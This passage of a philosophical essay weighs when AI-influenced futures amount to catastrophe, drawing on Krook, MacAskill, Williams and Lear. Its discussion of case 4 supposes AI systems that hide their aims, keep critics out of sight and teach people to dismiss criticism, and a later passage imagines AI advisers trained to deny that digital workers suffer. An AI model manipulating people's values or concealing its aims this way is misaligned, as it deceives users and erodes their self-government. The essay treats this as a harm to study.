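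The idea is open to abuse, since anyone who dislikes other people's choices can claim that their wants have shrunk. Adapting can also be wise. A climber who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has not deceived herself, and it would be insulting to tell her that her happiness is defective. Restoring the lost option avoids some of this arrogance, because it lets the people concerned answer for themselves. The people in case 4 have the power to run such trials, but would have little reason to ask for one if they did not feel anything was missing.

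Outsiders can also mistake discontented people for contented ones. Joshua Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, recalls that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by saying that their slaves were happy, and that visitors from the North saw them singing in the fields. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

### Losing the skill to judge

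Krook describes a future in which an AI far more intelligent than people acts in their best interests. As it improves, people let it make more of their decisions, including what to eat, whom to date and how to vote. Eventually those who decide for themselves only get worse results, and Krook thinks it would then be illogical to insist on doing so. People who stop making decisions lose the skill, and institutions come to resist human decisions because the AI's are faster and better. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to run an adult's life for the adult's own good. The singer Britney Spears continued to tour the world during her 13 years under one.

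There might be a tipping point. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI adviser makes the right choice 95 times in 100 and a woman makes it 85 times. If she chooses for herself, she makes ten more mistakes per hundred decisions than the adviser would. If she takes its advice for years and her own score falls to 65, choosing for herself means 30 more mistakes, even though the adviser has not improved. Once the gap is larger than almost anyone will accept, people practise even less and it keeps growing.

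Krook's argument is in tension with his claim that no reward can make up for losing one's autonomy. If that claim is true, it can never be illogical to keep making one's own decisions, however bad the results. He could answer that nobody gives up autonomy all at once. Someone who lets a machine choose dinner or the route to work gives up very little, so people may never reach a decision that seems worth refusing to hand over. This explains how they could pass the tipping point better than why they could not come back, since people can relearn skills, at least while somebody can still teach them.

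Many lost skills also do not matter for self-government. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They think people are disempowered by losing a skill only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on that judgement. Voters need some way of telling good advice from bad, but they do not need to know how to run a power station.

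Most of Krook's evidence on current AI is self-reported. In a Microsoft survey of 319 office workers, for example, those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. A more direct measurement comes from medicine, where AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen when doctors look for bowel growths that could turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, examined what happened at four Polish centres when doctors who had begun using this AI worked without it.

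They compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with 648 from the three months after. The share in which the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, about six more patients in every hundred left without the doctor finding a growth.

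Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so the season, a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could explain part of the drop. The review found no other study that measured such a loss of skill directly. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later examinations than doctors who had trained conventionally, but the study looked back at the work of only six doctors. Together, the two findings suggest that AI may weaken a skill people already have but help them acquire a new one, although neither study is strong enough to establish this.

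The Polish doctors' decline was detectable because a laboratory can check whether a growth is what the doctor thinks it is, but there is no comparable test for whether a society has become worse at judging what is fair. If voters' political judgement declined by a fifth, they would have to use the same weakened judgement to notice.

### From short studies to a whole society

These studies make case 4 less far-fetched. AI can already out-argue trained people, and listeners often fail to notice which of its claims are false. Skilled people may also lose some of their ability within months. None of the studies shows that such effects build up across a population over decades.

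Using the persuasion figures, suppose someone has one conversation a month with an AI that always pushes her in the same direction. Each conversation shifts her opinion by 12.9 points, and each shift fades steadily to 1.9 points over ten months. If the shifts simply added up, she would eventually be about 74 points from where she started on a 100-point scale. People's opinions surely do not work like that, so repeated conversations must lose some of their effect. But nobody knows how much, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research.

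AI systems would also have to push in the same direction. In an election, rival parties with equally persuasive AI might largely cancel each other out, as their advertisements often do now. A society is more likely to drift one way if a few companies supply nearly all the systems. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such companies could decide which positions their models argue for. Those models could also share a bias that nobody chose, and no rival would have a reason to correct it.

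Finally, researchers can measure AI's influence only by comparing people it has influenced with people it hasn't, such as participants who chatted about something neutral or doctors who had not yet used the AI. By the time of case 4, everyone has grown up with the same systems, leaving no uninfluenced group for comparison. A reply to Dai, *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, observes that it becomes harder and harder to work out what people would have valued if AI had never existed. The largest effects, if they exist, could be the hardest to see, so a lack of visible harm would be poor evidence of safety.

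### Telling legitimate influence from the rest

A defender of case 4 can object that everybody gets their values from somewhere, such as parents, schools, religions or advertisers, and that children without AI tutors would have picked up theirs from someone else. The same reply to Dai adds that a change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another.

People's values were also flawed before AI. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that discredit them. Distrust of strangers, for instance, could have helped people's ancestors survive without being any guide to how people should treat strangers. An AI that weakened this distrust might benefit people.

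Influence cannot be illegitimate merely because it changes people. A teacher who explains the theory of evolution and a cult that forbids its members from seeing their families both change people, but hardly anyone thinks they are equally acceptable. At least two tests can distinguish them.

One test is whether people would still endorse a desire after learning how they came to have it and thinking it over carefully. A violinist who learns that her parents filled the house with music so that she would love it will probably be grateful. A man who learns that a paid campaign gave him his fear of immigrants may want to get rid of it.

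Experiments can apply a version of this test. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew its purpose was to persuade them, although about 96 per cent of its claims met the study's standard of accuracy. Some of its influence therefore depended on people not knowing that purpose. This counts against that influence, but not decisively, because people who know someone wants to persuade them may also reject true claims.

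The other test is whether the influence leaves people open to contrary evidence. A good teacher tells pupils what the critics say and accepts that the critics will convince some of them. A cult keeps critics away, or trains members to treat every criticism as proof that outsiders are wicked. Applying this test only requires giving people good evidence against something they believe and seeing how they respond, not guessing what they would think under ideal conditions.

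The description of case 4 leaves out how the AI systems shaped people's wants, and the tests give different results depending on how they did it.

| Version of case 4 | Would people endorse their wants if they knew their origin? | Are they open to contrary evidence? | Do they govern themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI systems hid their aims and kept critics out of sight | Often not | Perhaps, but it rarely reaches them | No |
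| The AI systems explained themselves and taught opposing views fairly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The AI systems taught people to approve of whatever AI had taught them | Yes, because of that teaching | No | Probably not |
| Nobody steered; wants drifted and nobody kept track | Nobody can say | Yes, on matters of fact | Unclear |

People whose AI tutors taught them fairly and openly still govern themselves, even if their grandparents would find their wishes bizarre. They may not be able to tell which of their wishes came from the tutors, but few people today could tell which of theirs came from their parents.

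The endorsement test is unreliable for people who learned to approve of their own upbringing, because they reflect with the very values in dispute. Asking what they would think without any AI influence doesn't help if they grew up with AI tutors, because they have no earlier values to go back to. More reflection is not always safer either, since people have reasoned their way to atrocities that ordinary pity would have stopped. The evidence test works better for people who learned to approve of their upbringing, because they fail it by dismissing every criticism, however good.

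Neither test settles the case in which nobody steered people's preferences. Suppose people have gradually come to prefer the company of AI to that of other people. They know the facts about loneliness and health, and would change their minds if those facts changed, but they still prefer AI. We can't tell whether they would endorse this preference if they knew its full history, because nobody recorded that history.

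Defenders of the view that lasting influence is enough can say that people who do not govern themselves have lost their agency, so these cases do not refute the view. This reply works only if they decide in advance how to test for agency. It also makes the condition much harder to check, because fair elections and working courts no longer show that people have kept their agency.

When AI systems conceal their aims or teach people to dismiss all criticism, people's position is much like that in case 3, except that the systems achieve their aims by influencing voters instead of overruling them. If nothing could ever make these people want a change, this is a catastrophe for the same reason as case 3. If a journalist could expose the concealment next year and voters would respond, it is a grave wrong that they can still put right. The case in which nobody steered people remains unresolved. To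 be able to judge it, a society would have to start early by recording what its AI systems taught and maintaining some schools that didn't use them.

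## Whether free and prosperous people would reach a good future

Even if nobody has shaped what people want, they may decide that correcting a terrible error would require too great a sacrifice, or outvote the few who want to correct it. The argument from error correction therefore works only if people who are free, rich and well informed eventually want what is actually good.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that free and prosperous people would reach a good future by default. They argue that very few of the futures open to a surviving humanity would come close to the best one if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring it about. The essay is part of a series published by the research organisation Forethought on how good the future would be if humanity survived.

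### Common-sense utopia

The argument begins with an imagined world called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth, or elsewhere if they prefer, and all are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose among many cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and the natural world has recovered. Hardly any animals or digital minds suffer.

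Many people would be delighted with a free and prosperous world. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the name "easygoing liberalism" for the view that such a world is at least most of the way to the best possible future. On this view, individual freedom and material abundance are basically enough, because what matters is that people can live the lives they want, whatever those are.

To assess the view, they define three grades of future:

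- A best feasible future is one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, better than in all but one in 10,000 of the ways they might go.
- A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90 per cent of the value of a best feasible one.
- A mostly-great future has at least 50 per cent of that value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define the percentages. They assign 0 to human extinction with no worthwhile successor and 1 to a best feasible future. A world has a value of 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. So anyone who thinks that common-sense utopia is not mostly great must prefer the coin toss, with its even chance of extinction, to common-sense utopia. They admit that this is not intuitive, and argue for it by looking for flaws in the utopia that its inhabitants would not mind.

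A free and prosperous civilisation could still fall short by staying too small. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach in principle. If value rises in proportion to the resources people put to good use, a civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value possible.

Another is a mistake about what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, people who devote their resources to friendship and achievement are wasting most of them. If friendship and achievement matter in themselves, a society that turned itself into machines for feeling bliss would have lost nearly everything of value. The disagreement has little practical effect today, because money, health and education help people on either view, but it would matter a great deal to a society that could design its own descendants. Caution wouldn't remove the risk, because avoiding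 one of these mistakes can mean making the other.

### Value as a product of factors

Why should one flaw spoil a world that is otherwise excellent? Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, not their sum. Suppose there are five, such as happiness, freedom, variety, fairness and the treatment of non-humans, and a society scores 0.8 out of 1 on each:

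0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The society does well on everything, with an average score of 0.8, but achieves only a third of the possible value. A society with four perfect scores and one score of 0 has the same average but achieves none of that value. A society with equal scores would need about 0.87 on all five to achieve half the possible value.

They also model each of the five scores as random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034. The best future in a thousand is worth about 0.48. If that counts as the best feasible future, only about 1.6 per cent of futures reach half its value.

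These results depend on the scores being independent. A society that debates openly and takes evidence seriously will probably do well on several factors at once. If all five scores always rose and fell together, about 13 per cent of futures would reach half the value of the best in a thousand, which is still a minority but a much larger one than if the scores were independent.

The results also depend on letting a score fall to 0. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with one flaw to the life of someone who has everything except good mental health. Severe depression may leave her much closer to an ordinary life than to the best lives people have, but hardly anyone would say it makes her life worthless. If the lowest possible score were 0.5, the average future would be worth about 0.24 instead of 0.03. The model illustrates well how a single flaw could matter a lot, but it does not show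 how much any particular flaw matters.

Their more general argument does not need the five factors. It sorts theories of value by how goods and bads add up.

| How value adds up | What a mostly-great future requires |
|---|---|
| In proportion to resources, without limit | Nearly all reachable resources, put to almost exactly the best use |
| With a ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Much the same, because humanity's share of the universe is too small for the ceiling to matter |
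| With a ceiling on what humanity adds, counting goods and bads separately | Almost no bads anywhere, since one star system's worth could be too many |
| With a ceiling on what humanity adds, after subtracting bads from goods | Much less, so many futures qualify |

Only the last kind of theory makes a mostly-great future easy to reach, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On that theory, if a million galaxies full of misery exactly cancelled out a million full of happiness, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn the whole from something no better than extinction into a mostly-great future. The third kind is closer to the way many people judge a society. They would not require it to spread across space, but they would object strongly if somebody in it were being tortured.

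### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses a simple model to compare the danger of not surviving with the danger of surviving and doing badly:

EV ≈ S × F

EV is the expected value of the future. S is the chance that humanity avoids a future with almost no value, which could result from extinction or from AI that permanently takes over and creates nothing good. F is the average value of the future if humanity avoids that outcome, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

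MacAskill's illustration uses 0.8 for S and 0.1 for F, which are close to his own views. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Making survival certain would raise the expected value to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future the best feasible, with the risk to survival unchanged, would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72. The second gain is 36 times the first, as MacAskill also calculates. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would add as much expected value as removing all risk to survival.

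The comparison favours flourishing whenever S is greater than F. It favours survival for someone who gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of surviving and expects survivors to achieve half of what they could, because securing survival would then gain nine times as much as securing flourishing. MacAskill acknowledges that nobody can fully solve either problem, and that people may find it much harder to improve a distant future than to prevent an imminent disaster. He therefore claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

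An average also doesn't show what the individual futures are like. F would be 0.1 if every surviving future were a pleasant world worth a tenth of the best, or if 55 per cent were as good as possible and 45 per cent were as bad as the best is good. Nobody need suffer in the first case, but nearly half the futures in the second are horrors. MacAskill designed the model for setting priorities, and it is no use for deciding which futures are catastrophes.

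### Missing the best is different from doing grave wrong

It seems perverse to call a future with a hundred billion happy, free people a catastrophe because there might have been more of them or they might have been happier. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not call common-sense utopia a catastrophe, and they say that futures far short of the best could be truly wonderful.

The gambles show how far their measure can depart from ordinary judgement. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, even if it comes with a 99.999 per cent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such theories can seem fanatical, which is partly why they consider theories with a ceiling on value.

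Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider someone who thinks three theories are equally likely. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first theory, which sets no upper limit on value, and 0.8 on each of the other two, which do set one. The average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia just qualifies as mostly great. But this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every theory. They think more plausible methods give more weight to the theory without a limit, which would lower the average.

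Whatever the right figure is, it measures a missed opportunity. A teacher who enjoys her work and has a happy family has not suffered a disaster just because she could have founded a company worth billions. People in common-sense utopia are in a similar position. A total utilitarian, who thinks every additional happy life makes the world better, can reply that the missing lives are a real loss. But most people don't think a couple who stop at two children have deprived a third child of anything.

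A grave wrong is different because someone suffers it. The table applies this distinction to several flaws a free and rich world might have.

| Flaw | Who is wronged | Is it a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| People settle one star system and leave the rest empty | Nobody who exists | Only if lives that never begin count as losses |
| People seek friendship and achievement, although only pleasure has value | Nobody | Only if falling far short of the most pleasure possible is enough |
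| Digital workers enjoy their work, but people own them | The workers, if owning such a being is wrong in itself | Disputed |
| Owners shut down happy digital minds after each task | The minds, if death harms them | Disputed |
| Digital workers suffer in enormous numbers | The workers | Yes, on nearly every view that gives them moral weight |

People with very different moralities can agree that inflicting great suffering on millions is catastrophic. They agree much less about who counts, and therefore about which practices have victims. Someone who opposes abortion thinks a mass killing is already under way, while many of their neighbours do not. So the distinction between grave wrongs and missed opportunities does not settle every dispute, but it does mean that a counterexample to the view that lasting influence is enough should contain a grave wrong.

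### The argument from ongoing moral catastrophe

People who commit grave wrongs often believe that they are behaving well. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that citizens of today's liberal democracies, and Americans in particular, are probably doing so now. He requires three things of a moral catastrophe:

- The wrong is serious, which for harms means something closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience.
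- It is large in scale. His examples involve about a million victims a year, or something morally comparable.
- Responsibility is widespread, as it was when people who owned no slaves bought what slaves had produced.

His first argument is that nearly every other society has had horrific blind spots. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious, which would be a remarkable coincidence. He expects the first generation that gets everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right.

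Modern democracies have a free press, elections and far better science than Rome had. This gives us reason to expect that they will find their mistakes sooner, but much less reason to think that they have already found them all.

Williams's second argument relies on probability rather than history. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that abortion is not a moral catastrophe, and equally sure about the high rate of imprisonment and 13 other practices. If the 15 questions are independent, the chance that none of the practices is a catastrophe is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent, so it is more likely than not that at least one is.

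That figure changes if the questions are related. Some mistakes exclude each other, since a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If at most one of the 15 could be a mistake, the chance of no mistakes falls to 25 per cent. If a single confusion would make all 15 wrong, the chance rises to 95 per cent. Williams thinks a full list would be much longer and that some items would have a more than 5 per cent chance of being mistakes, both of which would strengthen his argument.

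Many readers would find some of his candidates far-fetched, such as the breaking of marriage vows by divorce, or the possibility that one half of each human brain contains a separate mind that the other half orders around. Others involve harms far too small to count as a civilisational catastrophe. The argument gives good reason to expect some serious moral error, but weaker reason to expect one that large.

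Much like the defenders of an open future, Williams recommends that a society make rapid intellectual progress, so that it discovers its errors, and stay flexible enough to act on what it learns. He gives the Corwin Amendment as an example of what to avoid. The US Congress passed it in 1861, and if the states had ratified it, the federal government would have lost the power to abolish slavery.

But he does not think the remedy makes a society blameless. A society that is on course to find its errors still has to correct them, and the catastrophe continues until it does. He therefore denies that openness is sufficient, although he thinks it important enough to justify sacrifices on the scale of a war.

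### Beings who cannot object

Many past wrongs ended partly because the victims fought back by arguing, striking, marching and building movements. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) contrasts those victims with the chickens that humans slaughter, about 200 million a day. If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, this is a moral catastrophe whose victims will never organise against it.

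So many animals are farmed that the harm may be great even on a low estimate of how much each one feels. Williams imagines that pigs are only a hundredth as conscious as humans and that the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. Slaughtering a hundred million pigs, as America does every year, would then be as wrong as killing a million people. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering on farms may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, which would mean the world is no better overall than it was centuries ago.

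Farming also suggests that people who recognise a wrong may not be willing to end it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog says in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* that nearly everyone opposes the suffering of farmed animals, but that even people who come to think they ought to give up meat mostly don't. Rich countries could afford to end the worst practices, and their citizens have the vote and the information, but they aren't motivated enough to accept the cost. Abundance could still help if it made meat grown without animals cheap.

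Bentham's Bulldog is more worried about wild animals, many of which die young of hunger, disease or predation. A future society might close its animal farms but deliberately preserve nature, including this suffering, because most people like nature as it is. Common-sense utopia avoids the problem only because Moorhouse and MacAskill specify that its animals hardly suffer.

Digital minds could make the numbers larger still. Suppose ten billion people each use a thousand digital workers, and 99 per cent of those workers feel fine. The other 1 per cent would be 100 billion suffering minds, ten for every human. The owners would have an interest in believing that the workers felt nothing, and they might train their AI advisers to agree. Developers could also design the minds never to complain.

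How much suffering it takes to ruin a future depends on how heavily suffering counts. MacAskill tentatively estimates that it deserves between four and ten times as much weight as happiness. If some beings in a population suffer exactly as intensely as the others are happy, the good and the bad cancel out when a fifth of the population suffers at a weight of four, or one in eleven at a weight of ten. MacAskill does not think such futures are the most likely way to lose value, and his series concentrates on making good futures better.

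Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a different danger, which comes from giving digital minds full rights. Digital populations could grow very quickly, so digital voters might soon outnumber human ones and control most of how society is run. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance could see this as the loss of almost everything of value. It also poses a problem for the view that lasting human influence is enough. Treating digital minds as equal citizens might end that influence, but denying them a vote could leave them at the mercy of people who profit from their work.

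### Whether people would come to agree

Even if very few possible futures are good, people might reach one by aiming for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought therefore considers whether most people with power might come to understand what is good and be motivated to bring it about.

This requires people to want whatever is good, even if it surprises them, which is an unusual motivation. A woman who campaigns against racism may care only about racism. To meet the requirement, she would have to be willing to change her aims if she learned that something else mattered more.

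There are several reasons for hope. People of all creeds value health, wealth and freedom, and most societies have abandoned slavery and improved their treatment of women. Future AI advisers could expose factual mistakes and bad reasoning. People who become enormously rich may also run out of things to buy for themselves, and could then spend most of their money on doing good even if they care about it only slightly.

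Forethought gives a reply to each of these:

- Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them says little about what people would do once everyone had plenty. Two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.
- People judge moral progress by the values that it produced. Some apparent agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation, after the American government had pushed hard for a ban.
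- People may ignore good advice. A man might suspect that after centuries of reflection he would no longer put his wife's interests above a stranger's, and still spend his money on her birthday present.
- The rich can find endless things to want. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that. With better technology they might want more galaxies, or more shrines to themselves.

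If objective moral truths exist, they may be so strange that people learn them without changing how they act. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who wanted only to maximise pleasure could still disagree about which experiences were best and which kinds of brain or computer produced them most efficiently.

This is a strong argument against expecting people to agree on the best future, but a weaker one against expecting them to end grave wrongs, which takes much less agreement. Abolitionists did not need to share a theory of the perfect life, and many disagreed about God, property and the role of women. But the doubts about motivation apply in both cases, as farming shows.

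### Whether trade could take the place of agreement

People who never agree might still bargain. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave both sides thinking that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. Someone who cares about recycling could promise to stop dropping litter if a neighbour who hates litter starts recycling.

The gains could be enormous in a large enough future. Forethought imagines one group that wants a common-sense utopia and another that wants as much happiness as possible. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy, both get almost everything they want.

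Trade could also protect digital minds when most people don't care about them. Suppose that everyone has the same income, and that one person in a hundred would give up a tenth of theirs to prevent digital suffering. Together they could offer 0.1 per cent of society's income. That would be enough if software that doesn't suffer cost almost nothing extra. But if the economy depended on the suffering and ending it cost 5 per cent of society's income, they would need 50 times as much money.

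The minds could not add to the offer themselves, because they would own nothing in such a society. Trade gives influence to those who have something to exchange, so animals and digital workers benefit only if someone richer acts on their behalf.

Forethought describes other obstacles. If two groups each want all available resources for one precise purpose, neither can give the other much without losing what it cares about. If a few people hold all the power, the right moral view may have no supporters among them. A majority could ban what a minority values most.

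Threats may be the worst problem. Someone who learned that the minority would pay to prevent suffering could threaten to cause more of it unless they paid him. If they paid, they would have less money to help others, even if nobody suffered. If they refused and he carried out the threat, the result could be worse than if nobody had cared about suffering.

MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at between 5 and 10 per cent of what it could be. He previously put it below 1 per cent, but raised it because of the chances of convergence and trade. These numbers are not based on data. They are estimates of how close people would come to the best future, and Forethought gives no figure for how likely people would be to commit a grave wrong.

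### Case 5

The people in case 5 keep their influence and an open future but never discover that their digital minds suffer. Their world may seem to them just like common-sense utopia.

Perhaps the best defence of the view that lasting influence is enough is that digital minds are people too. Because they have no say in anything, most people in this world have no influence, and the condition is not met. This is a fair reply if the minds can form plans and would use a vote. But if they are more like chickens, able to suffer but not to understand politics, a share of power would not help them because they could not use it. A defender would then have to add that people must be decent to every being that can suffer, which may well be right but is not a condition about influence.

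People might have discovered the truth later, but that would not help the minds that had already suffered. The innocence of the error also matters little. Williams argues that a sincere believer in a monstrous cause may deserve less punishment but has still taken part in something monstrous, and the victims suffer just as much either way.

If Seth is right that consciousness depends on being alive, ordinary computers will never suffer, but the same case can be made with animals. A free and wealthy society could farm trillions of them in pain and remain convinced that they felt very little. Anyone who still rejects the verdict would then have to hold that only human suffering counts. That position is consistent, but it implies that no amount of nonhuman suffering matters, however intense.

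Case 5 is therefore a civilisational catastrophe, so lasting human influence over an open future is not enough to avoid one. This implies, uncomfortably, that the treatment of farmed animals today may be a catastrophe of the same kind. But it would be strange to reject the verdict because it is uncomfortable, since a prosperous Roman could have rejected a verdict on slavery for the same reason.

It is less clear whether case 5 is also an existential catastrophe. The suffering never ends, so the loss is in fact permanent. But the people in it could have corrected this at any time, and Bostrom's category of flawed realisation covers only futures that nobody can correct.

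## Whether the loss of human work, practices and culture can be a catastrophe

Case 5 is a catastrophe because of what its victims suffer. In case 6 nobody suffers like that or has done anything cruel, but people's work has lost its point because AI does it better. If case 6 is also a catastrophe, a civilisation can end while its members go on living, free and conscious.

Something like this has already happened to a number of peoples. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the American philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear examined the case of the Crow, a nation of the northern Great Plains who gave up hunting buffalo and settled on a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century.

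### What the Crow lost

In the late 1920s Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman. He talked at length about his youth, but said of the years after the buffalo went away that "the hearts of my people fell to the ground" and "After this nothing happened."

Plainly a lot had happened. Rather than take the remark as a sign of depression, Lear asked what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was bearing witness to something true about the world. In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, an interview about the book, Lear says he does not know what the chief really meant.

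Lear's answer depends on what the Crow called counting coups, which the philosopher Charles Taylor explains in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books. In battle, a Crow warrior would plant a stick in the ground to mark a line he would defend to the death. The Crow moved with the herds and had no fixed borders, so such acts forced their enemies to recognise which hunting grounds were theirs. After the buffalo had gone and wars between tribes had stopped, a man could still plant a stick in the ground, but he could not count a coup, or even try and fail, because nothing he did would have that meaning.

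Lear compares two people who cannot order a buffalo burger. The first learns that the restaurant has run out because the last buffalo is dead. The second lives at a time when there are no restaurants and nothing anyone does counts as ordering. The Crow were in the second position, and the loss affected far more than warfare because so much of their life had depended on war. Girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits, women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and people prayed mainly for success in war. A man whose father had taught him to be a warrior no longer knew what raising a son well would involve. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

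Lear claims that the Crow lost the concepts they had used to tell success from failure, whereas people who fail still know what they were trying to do. *What does it mean to hope?*, in The Christian Century, quotes Lear's conclusion that without those concepts there was "no importantly first-person narrative to tell" of the later years.

Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear’s Radical Hope*, objects that Lear fails to distinguish two kinds of loss, devastation and collapse. A widower suffers devastation because he can no longer live with the woman he loves, but he knows exactly what he misses. A man who has fallen out of love suffers collapse because he cannot understand what he ever saw in her. Dreyfus points out that both customers in Lear's restaurant example could be like the widower, since people can feel nostalgic about restaurants too. It is unclear whether Plenty Coups still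 admired the old warrior's life or had come to find it incomprehensible.

Dreyfus considers collapse the deeper loss, though it may hurt less. In case 6, collapse could follow the other kind of loss. The last boatbuilder whose neighbours needed his boats would grieve, but his great-granddaughter might not see what there was to grieve.

Taylor also explains why people in modern societies find it hard to imagine the Crow's situation. If classical concerts disappeared tomorrow, a virtuoso violinist would suffer a terrible blow, but she could still succeed as a wife, a churchgoer or a campaigner, because those roles do not depend on the violin. A Crow warrior had no such separate roles. Taylor thinks modern economies cause milder versions of this loss, as when a mine closes and a village loses what it was organised around.

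Replacing translators with AI would therefore affect them roughly as the end of concerts would affect the violinist. The effect would resemble what happened to the Crow only if AI made most of a person's roles pointless at about the same time. In Case 6, AI does this to work and skill but leaves marriage, friendship and religion, which the Crow's loss also disrupted.

### How Plenty Coups answered

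As a boy, Plenty Coups went into the wilderness to seek a dream, as Crow custom encouraged. He dreamed that the old way of life would end, and that the Crow would survive if they learned to listen like the chickadee, which in Crow tradition learns from the successes and failures of others. The dream did not show what kind of life would follow. Lear calls Plenty Coups's response radical hope, because he hoped for something good that no one yet had the concepts to describe.

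Plenty Coups acted on this hope by leading the Crow into farming. He also supported the United States against rival tribes, because he thought that was the only way to keep Crow land. He told young Crow to go to university so that white people could not use knowledge to oppress them. In the early twentieth century he took delegations to Washington that successfully lobbied for the Crow to keep control of large territories. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader who had fought the government, thought such cooperation dishonourable. Lear declines to choose between them, but Taylor thinks Lear's book shows that Plenty Coups was more realistic.

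In a review that shares the book's title, Nader Chokr asks whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be Crow "in any recognizable and respectable way". Lear's later experience suggests that they remained Crow. Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, spent a year struggling over the design of an exhibition of Crow history and art at the Field Museum in Chicago. At the celebration a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear believes she had. He told the University of Notre Dame that nobody in the old warrior culture could have understood her achievement in those terms, but that about a century later the Crow had revived the idea with a new meaning.

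The remark at the ceremony shows that a concept can return after generations in which nobody could use it, at least when a living community has kept the memory of it, though one remark does not prove that a culture has recovered. The concept may also return in a quite different form, since the people in Chicago were not defending a hunting ground.

### What came from coercion and what came from loss of meaning

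Nobody forces the people in case 6 to give up anything, whereas the American government coerced the Crow. A treaty of 1851 recognised about 38 million acres as theirs, and their reservation now covers about 2.3 million. The government also banned wars between tribes and repeatedly broke its agreements with Native Americans, although Chokr, summarising Lear, says that no one defeated the Crow in battle or removed them from their lands by force. Taylor says culture death among indigenous peoples led to demoralisation, alcohol and drug abuse, domestic violence and children dropping out of school. But poverty, stolen land and badly run reservations could have caused much of this even if every tradition had survived.

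So the history of the Crow is poor evidence for how much people would suffer in case 6, but better evidence for Lear's claim about meaning, which does not depend on coercion. Suppose a cattle disease had killed the buffalo, the tribes had made peace voluntarily, and every Crow family had received a generous income for life. The Crow would have avoided most of the misery, but planting a stick in the ground would still not have counted as a coup.

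Consent also matters because people who choose a change can usually stop halfway and keep what they value. This applies less to case 6 than it seems to. A hospital may switch to machine surgeons to save more patients, and each patient who prefers the machine chooses sensibly. Nobody decides that there should be no more human surgeons, and by the time people notice, the last good teachers of surgery may have retired.

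### Philosophers who ask for more than survival

*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter in the same book as *Endgame Philosophy*, criticises writers on existential risk for using "existential" to mean only that humanity's existence is in danger. It also criticises them for ignoring the philosophers who gave the word its other sense, which is about what it is like to live a finite life and have to make sense of it. Some older writers on technology connected the two senses.

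One was Hans Jonas, whose fear of losing the only morally responsible beings came up earlier. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that modern technology had created a new duty to act in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He thought technology had cast doubt on two assumptions of older ethics, that people would always exist and that they would always be much the same. According to *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being* (de Oliveira, 2025), Jonas later distinguished a duty to ensure that future people exist from a duty concerning the condition in which they live. The first has priority, since there can be no good human life without humans.

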